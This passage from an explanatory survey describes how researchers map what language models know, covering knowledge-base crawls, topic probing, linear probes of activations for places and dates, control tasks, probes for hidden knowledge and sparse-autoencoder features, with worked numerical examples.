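Hu and colleagues are cautious about the word "knowledge". Their database contains false and contradictory statements, so they find that it fits only the least demanding of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues adapted from philosophy. They would accept "belief base" as an equally good name.

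### Epistemic twins

Razniewski and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely study models through such databases. Their essay *Epistemic Twins* (2026) points out that studies of a model's internal workings, like prepared questions, find only what the experimenter thought to look for. An epistemic twin is a large, readable approximation of the model's factual knowledge, or beliefs. Researchers build it without a particular hypothesis and can then search it for anything.

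A model can't count its own contents. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows, the reply mentioned anything from millions to billions, while one query of the database returns 1.2 million. Nobody who built v1.5 was looking for Linnaeus, but he was easy to find once the dates were in one place. The method also works on closed models, and other researchers can check a claim against the same data years later, even if the model is no longer available.

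However, "twin" is too strong a word when two copies share only a third of their entities. A user who finds no entry can't tell whether the model lacks the fact, the crawl took another path, or OpenAI trained the model to withhold it. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no phone numbers or email addresses in v1.5 and describe GPT-4.1's knowledge as well filtered. But the crawl shows only that the model didn't offer such details in reply to a general request for facts.

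Another problem is that a model can produce a fact in answer to one kind of question but not another, as Elhelo and colleagues found. A triple in GPTKB records that the model produced the fact once, in a list, when given the subject. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer to an ordinary question.

Developers of a twin could answer some of these objections by recording how many crawls produced each triple, in which languages, and whether the model confirms it in other formats. A single crawl of GPT-4.1 costs $14,000, so this would soon become expensive. Totals over millions of entries are more trustworthy than single entries because random omissions largely cancel out, though the gender figures show that systematic omissions do not.

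### From names to topics

GPTKB can only follow names, so it misses most of what a textbook contains. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, collected short statements instead, which they call knowledge atoms. A statement can give a fact, connect ideas or describe a procedure, such as how rescaling gradients that grow too large keeps training stable. They took three topics from their own field (deep learning, machine learning systems and probabilistic methods) and compared four strategies for getting as many statements as possible out of a model:

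- Sequential probing repeats questions such as "What else?"
- Reflection has the model look for gaps in its earlier answers and then fill them.
- Recursive taxonomy has the model divide the topic into subfields, divide those again, and then list what it can about each of the smallest ones.
- Multi-perspective probing puts the questions to several invented experts, such as an engineer and a legal scholar.

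After each round, software merges statements that are nearly identical, and another model decides the doubtful cases. The process stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if a round adds fewer than three new statements, if less than 10% of its output is new, or if the collection grows by less than 1%. Under the last rule, the process stops if a round adds only 19 statements to a collection of 2,000. Yang and colleagues call this saturation, but it means only that the strategy being used now produces few new statements.

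The number of statements collected depended heavily on the questioning strategy. With Llama-3.1-405B, a taxonomy with five branches at each of two levels produced about six times as many statements as one with two branches at each level, and at least 20 times as many as sequential probing or reflection. Most of what the model could state on these topics never came up when the researchers simply kept asking for more. The number of statements grew almost in proportion to the number of small subfields, which rose from 4 to 25. A still finer division would probably have produced many more statements, so the counts depend on the method as much as on the model.

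To compare models, Yang and colleagues pooled all their statements, removed duplicates and calculated each model's share of the pool:

recall = valid statements from the model / all valid statements in the pool

Average recall rose with model size, from 27.3% for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 36.9% with 70 billion, but only to 39.0% with 405 billion. Among smaller models from different developers, Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest recall in all three topics (36% to 43%) and Llama-3.1-8B the lowest (24% to 30%), with a DeepSeek model in between. A version of the Qwen model specialised in programming had lower recall than the general one in every topic, and only about half as much in probabilistic methods.

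The recall figures for the three Llama models add up to between 102% and 105%, depending on the topic. They would add up to 100% if the models had no statements in common, and to 300% if all three had produced exactly the same statements. At most about 4% of the pooled statements can therefore have come from more than one model. Models from the same family surely agree on much more of deep learning than that. Either the software failed to match statements that expressed the same idea in different words, or each model produced a small sample from a very large stock. In both cases, recall measures how many statements a model produced compared with the others, and a low figure doesn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge in the others' statements.

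Yang and colleagues also report an "accuracy" of 77% to 93% for the Llama models. This is the share of statements that another model classified as proper knowledge of the topic, as opposed to filler such as "deep learning is useful", and it doesn't measure whether the statements are true. They also had people examine a sample of 96 statements, 56 of which were accepted as valid. Of those 56, 80% were confirmed as correct, the rest seemed plausible, and none was found to be wrong.

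They attribute the differences between developers to the training data, but they had no access to the corpora. The developers also trained their models differently after pretraining, which can change how much a model writes and in what style.

### Random texts and regular grids

Following names or subfields always favours what lies close to the starting point. One alternative is to give the model no topic, have it generate many texts and count the subjects that come up. This is the nearest equivalent to drawing names at random from a register, but common subjects would dominate the sample. Finding a subject with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a text would take about a million texts. With a chatbot, the results would also depend heavily on later training, which shapes how it begins a text.

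For a few kinds of knowledge, researchers can list every possible question beforehand. The blogger who had models label points on the globe as land or water did this with latitude and longitude. A grid with a point every two degrees needs only 16,200 questions. Because every point gets the same question, an empty stretch of the map means that the model answered "water" there, whereas an empty spot in GPTKB may mean only that nobody asked. Anyone can also compare the result with a real map point by point. (A fair score has to give less weight to points near the poles, where the grid lines crowd together.)

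The same idea works with other scales. A model could rate every musical genre for qualities such as tempo and loudness, and the ratings would serve as coordinates in a space of genres, sometimes called a vector ontology. Measurements from recordings would show how accurate the positions are. But the researcher chooses the scales, so the map can't reveal a dimension they didn't think of.

All of these maps are built from the model's answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can also search the activations for a place's coordinates.

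## Reading chosen facts from a model's activations

A crawl or a grid of questions collects only what the model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record its activations and check whether they encode a chosen property, such as a city's latitude. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the property from the activations. The classifiers Allen-Zhu and Li used to look for the employers of invented people were probes.

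### A probe for latitude

To build a latitude probe, researchers run the names of many cities through the model, save the activations at the last token of each name, and look up the true latitudes. They then look for a set of weights, one for each activation, that makes the weighted sum come as close as possible to the latitude:

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

Suppose that each city had only two activations, and that three cities served for the fit:

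| City | a₁ | a₂ | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 1.4 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Cairo | 0.5 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Nairobi | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |

The weights 40 and 10 fit all three exactly. The real test uses cities that played no part in the fit. If Rome's activations are 0.8 and 0.4, the probe predicts 36, and the true latitude is 42. If Lima's are 0.2 and −0.2, it predicts 6, and the true latitude is −12. Researchers usually score such predictions with R²:

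R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The errors are 6 and 18 degrees, and their squares add up to 360. The true latitudes are each 27 degrees from their average of 15, and the squares of those distances add up to 1,458. R² is 1 − 360/1,458, or about 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, one that always guessed the average would score 0, and one that did worse than that would get a negative score.

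Real models have thousands of activations per token, and with that many weights a regression can fit almost any set of numbers, including random ones. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights. It minimises

Σ (true − predicted)² + λ Σ w²

where researchers choose λ by leaving out training examples and predicting them. One calculation gives the best weights, w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where A has a row of activations for each city, y lists the latitudes, and I is the identity matrix.

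### Places and dates in Llama-2

By 2009, researchers had recovered the rough positions of cities from word statistics, but only for a few hundred well-known cities. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted ridge probes to Llama-2 activations for tens of thousands of names. The table gives R² on names not used to fit the probes.

| Dataset | Names | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 70 billion |
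|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, year of release | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines, date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the location before giving the name also made little difference, so the model seems to compute a place's position whether or not it is asked to. But putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered accuracy.

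Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the most obvious objection, that the activations might only indicate which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from its training labels where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France, without the model representing where France is.

To test this, they left out one country at a time and fitted the probe on the rest. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places from the country. It rose much more when they left out a borough of New York, from 0.262 to 0.433, and hardly at all when they left out a century of historical figures, from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe typically put a missing country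 in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned more than which region each place belongs to, because the model could also have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

### A map or the company words keep

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a model that can simulate causes and effects. They argue against the view that a model holds only a huge collection of superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much a probe can recover from such statistics by fitting the same kind of probe to static word vectors. These are fixed embeddings that summarise only which other words a word tends to occur with. No network processes the name, and he averaged the vectors when a name had several words.

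Average word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on years of death. They can't distinguish places or people with the same name, so Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The next table compares both kinds of vector on the names that have an article vector.

| Source of the numbers | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
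|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.61 and 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Vectors of Wikipedia articles | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The words most closely associated with eastern places include British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those associated with western places include "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these words give a fair idea of a place's longitude, even though none of them refers to longitude.

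Coarse information can also produce a high R². Guessing the average position of the places in each country would score 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude. Knowing only the century of a person's death would give almost exactly 1.00, because the dataset covers nearly 3,000 years. Within countries, the probe on Llama-2 ordered places poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average.

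One of his results supports Gurnee and Tegmark. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Removing information that the static vectors also contained lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model holds some geographic detail within countries that simple word associations lack, although a probe fitted to the whole world makes little use of it.

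The map and statistics explanations may also be compatible. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically that statistics on which words occur together are enough to produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements in word embedding models. Its predictions also hold for larger language models. A model could thus acquire a rough map by learning word associations. Either way, an inventory of what the model has taken in would include a town's location. It is still unclear whether the model could use that location as a person uses a map, for instance to work out the distance between two towns that no text mentions together.

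Barenholtz found the same problem with claims about inner states. Other researchers had found a direction in the activations of 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences without pain. Averaged word vectors separated them too, ranking a painful sentence above a painless one 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the models. The researchers had also reported that pushing activations along the pain direction changed the models' behaviour, which word vectors cannot explain.

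### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well by doing part of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 labels at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A word had the same label wherever it occurred. The labels had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined

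selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with a layer of 1,000 units got almost the same score on parts of speech, 97.3%, but it memorised 92.8% of the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the layer to ten units barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech and raised its selectivity to 16.6 points.

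The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower on the first. The probe may be more accurate there only because the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

Other researchers accept the need for a control but doubt this one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so the best solution is memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the random labels and would have counted as the least selective, although another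 test in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a high score on random labels. Activations can also contribute, because they identify the word, which is what a probe needs to look up its label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still recommends selectivity for checking whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations.

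Gurnee and Tegmark addressed the same worry by making their probes smaller. They reduced the thousands of activations to the few combinations that vary the most, which left the probe with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. With only a few of these combinations, the probe put places and dates in roughly the right order, but it needed many more to predict exact coordinates. The probe is therefore unlikely to have memorised the order.

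### Changing an activation

Even when information is in the activations, the model may never use it. A network computes a great deal as a by-product, and a probe's success doesn't show whether the information it detects is one of those by-products. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations that encode it and see whether the output changes.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. One such neuron, in the smallest Llama-2 model, tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and holding this neuron alone at different values changed the decade the model predicted. When they switched off a neuron for location, the loss rose most on words such as "Europe" at the end of a sentence about Mount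 Etna. These are the contexts with the largest effects, so they show what the neuron can contribute but not how much the model depends on it.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) shifted the whole set of activations at the end of a title towards a target year between 1950 and 2020, then measured the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. How well this worked depended heavily on the year and the layer. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues fitted probes to the positions of objects in a synthetic dataset, then intervened to test whether the model uses what the probes found. They take their results as evidence that language models represent physical space linearly.

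An intervention that changes the output is stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the output depends on the altered activations. But a large enough change can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to these is weak evidence of how it ordinarily answers. If removing a direction has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have the same information elsewhere.

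### From word counts to straight lines

Probing studies rarely check their conclusions against the model's training data, as *LUMOS* (2026) points out. Merullo and colleagues (2025) made this check in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using models whose training corpora are public. They asked how often the two parts of a fact have to appear together in a corpus before the model represents the relation between them in a simple, linear form.

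Take the relation between a country and its capital. The model turns its activations for "France" into activations from which it predicts "Paris", and the computation between them passes through many nonlinear layers. The relation counts as linear if one formula gives nearly the same result for every country:

object ≈ W × subject + b

Here "subject" and "object" stand for the two sets of activations, W is a table of weights, and b is a fixed shift. Merullo and colleagues computed W by averaging the model's derivatives over a few examples. These derivatives measure how much each object activation changes when each subject activation changes slightly. Unlike a probe, the formula is not trained on labels. Merullo and colleagues then tested it in two ways.

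- *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the formula leads to the same next token as the full model.
- *Causality* is the share of cases in which running the formula backwards changes the model's answer as intended. To make the model say "Rome" when asked for the capital of France, one adds W⁻¹ × (object for Rome − object for Paris) to the activations for "France".

The strength of these linear representations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object occur together in the corpus. Above a certain average count, relations almost always passed the causality test:

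| Model | Average joint occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1,097 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 1,998 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 4,447 |

The timing of the occurrences within pretraining made no difference. If a relation's pairs had occurred in training often enough by an early checkpoint, that checkpoint was likely to represent the relation linearly, even though the model was still weak in general. Some relations became linear well below the threshold, so a low count does not rule out a linear representation.

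Results from the two OLMo models suggest that smaller models need more repetition, as the Hubble results did for memorising passages. GPT-J's lower threshold is harder to interpret because its corpus and training differ from OLMo's. The counts are also averages over all the pairs in a relation, and nobody varied them on purpose. Common relations may be easier to represent for other reasons, for instance because well-known countries and capitals also occur in many different kinds of sentence. An experiment with planted facts, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, could show whether the count itself is responsible.

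Merullo and colleagues also used the connection in reverse, to estimate word counts from a model. They trained a regression to predict the known counts in one model's corpus from measurements of linearity in that model. Then they applied it to another model with a different corpus and to relations the regression had not seen. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates were better with the measurements of linearity than with the model's accuracy and token probabilities alone. They were best for relations involving countries, which resembled many of those in the training set, and very poor for stars and their constellations. They could also change a lot depending on the subject, for example between Prince William and Prince Harry.

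An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten wouldn't show whether a corpus contained a particular page. But for open-weight models with secret corpora, even a rough count would help explain why a model knows one subject and not another. The method does not work on closed models, because it needs their activations.

### Ranking the makers of a bus

Probes can also test whether a model has stored the answer to a question it gets wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a method of scoring ranks possible answers:

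K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. A model's K can vary with how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output token probabilities, while internal scores can use anything inside the model. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a significantly higher average K over a set of facts than every external score does.

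One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters gave scores to two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
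| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

For the second column of scores, the researchers showed the model the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. "Volvo Buses" gets no credit in that column for its pairing with "BMW Group" because the two have the same score. The probe is a linear classifier on the model's activations for the question and the answer.

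Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another model mark them. For 64% of the questions, the sample didn't include the reference answer, so they added it by hand.

The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four relations. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's, so if the external score gave 0.5, the probe would give 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. The best external method was always to ask the model whether an answer was correct, so the models could often recognise answers that they were unlikely to generate.

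For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's attempts were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once it was added. The share falls to 7.2% if the answer's generation probability must also be below 1%. Such answers limit how many facts repeated sampling can get out of a model. Ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 raised this only to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

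### What the probe may have learned

The probe was trained on labelled answers, unlike the external scores, but its advantage almost certainly doesn't come from having learned the test facts. Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from its 2,000 training questions, and for marriages they also made sure that nobody who was a subject in training was an answer in the test. Halving the training set made little difference.

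However, the probe could have learned to recognise correct answers partly by how neat or typical their wording is. In training, the correct examples were only those first-choice answers from the model that matched the reference word for word, while the incorrect ones were sampled with much more randomness than usual. The answers that the researchers added by hand also had the reference wording, so a probe that relied on wording would favour them over many wrong answers without any information about the facts in question. The wrong candidates in the test were the model's own plausible guesses, which are harder to rule out by wording, but testing a classifier on the text of each answer alone would still be a useful check.

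Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran that kind of check on a different task, in which models wrote conclusions to logical arguments. Ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the activations. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to detect, so such features may have much less to detect when the answers are short company names.

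In a second experiment, a model with 600 million parameters judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time, yet a linear probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964. Much of this knowledge was already visible in the model's output scores. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 on the same measure. That difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was never low enough for the model to answer "no". Subtracting one fixed number from it raised the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

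On this account, most hidden knowledge can be read from the model's output probabilities, and the model merely sets the threshold between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. That can explain much of the difference between what a model answers and what a probe finds. For instance, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) reports that one probe predicted the right option more often than the model chose it, while another predicted the model's own choice, often with over 90% accuracy. A model that tends to favour certain options would give a similar result.

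It explains the 40% gap less well. K depends only on the order of the answers, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged. Also, Villuri and colleagues tested judgements about premises in the prompt, using small models and artificial English texts, whereas *Inside-Out* is about facts stored in the parameters. A fairer test of the gap would use the same 2,000 labelled examples to tune the external scores.

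Another check compares a probe on the model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same questions and answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses this comparison to isolate information found only in the model's own activations. If another model's activations predict the first model's errors equally well, the probe may only be detecting which questions are hard. The paper also cites earlier work in which predictors trained on past answers from several models did about as well as probes made for a single model.

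Sok and colleagues' experiments with first-token hints and Calderon and colleagues' experiments with thinking give some support for hidden knowledge from behaviour alone. The models in *Inside-Out* therefore probably had stored some of the answers they never gave, but a good deal of the 40% may come from what the probe learned from its labels.

A probe for correctness is also limited as a way to map what a model took in, because it could classify a thoroughly learned falsehood as correct. *Masked by Consensus* cites a finding that when a model gives a false answer because it retrieved incorrect knowledge, its internal states look the same as for a correct answer. Other probes avoid this problem, but they all need labels. Gurnee and Tegmark could probe for latitude because Wikipedia's editors had already recorded it for tens of thousands of places, but no such list exists for most of the concepts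 a model may have picked up.

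## Finding concepts without choosing them in advance

Without a list of labels, a researcher could look at the activations one at a time and note what makes each go up or down. Many activations come from single units called neurons. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes mapping a model harder than it would be if one neuron responded only to bridges and another only to sadness.

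### More concepts than neurons

A layer computes a few thousand activations for each token, and a large model has to handle far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many activations, and fits in extra concepts by letting the directions overlap. Three concepts can share two activations like this:

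| Concept | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 |
| Sadness | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Addition | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A sad text might produce the activations −0.45 and 0.78, which is 0.9 times the sadness pattern. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a concept's pattern and adding the products measures how much of that concept is present. This gives 0.9 for sadness and about −0.45 for the other two concepts, so setting negative results to zero leaves only sadness. The first activation alone would not be enough to identify sadness, because a text about addition also produces −0.45.

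The arrangement works less well when concepts occur together. A text about both a bridge and sadness at full strength gives a reading of only 0.5 for each. Researchers call this interference. It does little harm if each text involves only a few of the many concepts the model can represent.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such patterns from activations alone. It is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns a token's activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, one for each entry in a dictionary, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activations:

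fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each entry, or feature, has a pattern eᵢ for detecting it and a pattern dᵢ for rebuilding, and cᵢ and b are fixed shifts. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises every active feature, so the network learns to describe each token with few of them. Multiplying by |dᵢ|, the length of the pattern, prevents the network from reducing this penalty by shrinking all the f's and lengthening the patterns to compensate.

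In the small example, an autoencoder that had found the three patterns would describe the sad text as 0.9 for sadness and zero for the rest. It would rebuild the activations exactly, so the loss would be 0.9λ. Unlike a linear probe, the autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of sadness. It finds the pattern because using it makes the descriptions shorter.

Earlier work had applied the method to much smaller models, including one with a single layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They recorded activations halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries, the largest with 33.6 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

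Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of those tested, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A random sample of features was also easier to interpret than a random sample of neurons.

### Where the labels come from

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. When there are millions of features, they use another language model for this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure: the model compares texts where the feature is strong with texts where it is weak and proposes a concept. A model then marks whether new texts contain that concept, and the researchers check how well the marks match the feature's activity.

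Templeton and colleagues chose four features because they were easy to interpret. For each feature, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 passages matched its label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly matched its label well, but those that activated it weakly matched less well. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

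It is harder to measure whether a feature responds *every* time its concept comes up. One basic check used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature was the most active feature in each language.

A label can work well for finding a concept's feature but poorly for describing what that feature responds to, or the reverse. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that responds to all tigers but also to cars. Someone looking for a tiger feature would find it, but someone who starts from the feature and sees mostly tigers might never notice the cars.

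### One sentence and one line of code

*Scaling Monosemanticity* examines how the model completes the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The model should continue with "sad" rather than "happy", although the prompt contains neither word.

To find which features matter, the researchers estimated each one's effect on the choice:

effect ≈ activation of the feature × (its pattern · gradient of [score for "sad" − score for "happy"])

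They then switched off each feature in turn and measured the actual effect, which had a correlation of 0.8 with the estimate. The same two features ranked highest by both measures. One responds when someone wants time alone, and is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to grief and crying, and is active on "John feels". The model seems to have represented John's sadness before it had to produce the word for it.

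Some features track what a piece of code does. One is active on functions that add two numbers, whatever their names, and on functions that call another function that adds. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for the result for 1 and 2, and it correctly answered 2. When they held the addition feature at five times its highest normal value, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This feature belongs with ways of doing things, one of the four layers described at the start, and prepared questions and crawls reveal little about that layer.

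One cruder intervention set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. Because the feature never reaches such values in normal use, this reveals little about its ordinary role. Templeton and colleagues also found features for lying and biological weapons, but they warn that a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

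### Neighbourhoods and missing boroughs

Features with similar patterns tend to have related meanings, even though no one supplied these groupings. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, further from those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further still from those for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye. One feature for inner conflict has features for legal conflicts and trade-offs on one side and features for guilt and reluctance on another.

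The detail depends on the size of the dictionary. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became eleven narrower ones in the largest. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Entries | Dead | Live entries | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
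| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Larger dictionaries also had features for things the smallest lacked, such as earthquakes. But the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurs in text. The researchers tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that is slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live entries. Yet it would occur 15,000 times in a corpus of 15 trillion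 tokens, giving a model many chances to learn about it.

This link may come from the autoencoder's training rather than from the model itself. The autoencoder was trained on text much like the model's pretraining data, so a rare concept may lack a feature because the autoencoder's training text contained few examples of it.

A concept can also be present without a feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if each concept may use one or two entries, 1,414 entries offer enough combinations for a million concepts. This doesn't guarantee that a network could use them all, but it means the number of features is a poor estimate of the number of concepts.

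### Browsing a dictionary

Anyone can explore features of open-weight models on Neuronpedia, a public website. Each feature has a page with its proposed label and the passages that activate it most. A user can search the labels for a subject, enter a sentence to see which features respond to each token, or turn a feature up to see how the model's output changes. Many of the dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. Its second edition covers the Gemma 3 family.

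Someone who wants to know what a Gemma model has taken in about stubbed toes could enter the question from the Forum post and see whether features for minor injuries, painkillers or medical references activate. This may reveal connections that no one would have thought to include in a quiz. But a language model guessed the features' labels from a few passages, so a feature labelled "painkillers" is worth testing on new sentences, including some that describe painkillers without using their usual names.

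### Why December lies near Christmas

The layout of a feature map depends partly on which words occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with a network small enough that they knew every concept in it. They cut Wikipedia text into 1.6 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. The network had to squeeze each list of words into far fewer numbers and then recover it. Its reading for a word i, before negative results become zero, is

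|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bias

Here fᵢ is 1 if the chunk contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the word's pattern. The sum over all other words j is the interference. Interference helps when words often appear together, although earlier theory treated it as noise that a network should minimise. If the patterns for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of one raises the reading for the other, which is usually correct.

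Sharing patterns also works with smaller parameters. When a network represents 10,000 words using 1,000 numbers, its squared parameters must add up to about 10,000 to keep every word separate and filter out the noise, but only about 1,000 if it relies fully on the correlations. Many training recipes penalise large parameters, and with that penalty Prieto and colleagues' network grouped verbs, names and sports into clusters. Without the penalty, it still formed these clusters when limited to 200 numbers, but they were weaker with 800.

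The patterns for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in real language models. The circle was already in the data, because each month tends to share chunks with its neighbours. Like the static word vectors that recovered rough maps of the world, this result shows how much structure a network can learn from which words appear together. But the small network had nothing else to learn from, so the result doesn't show that language models form their circles for the same reason.

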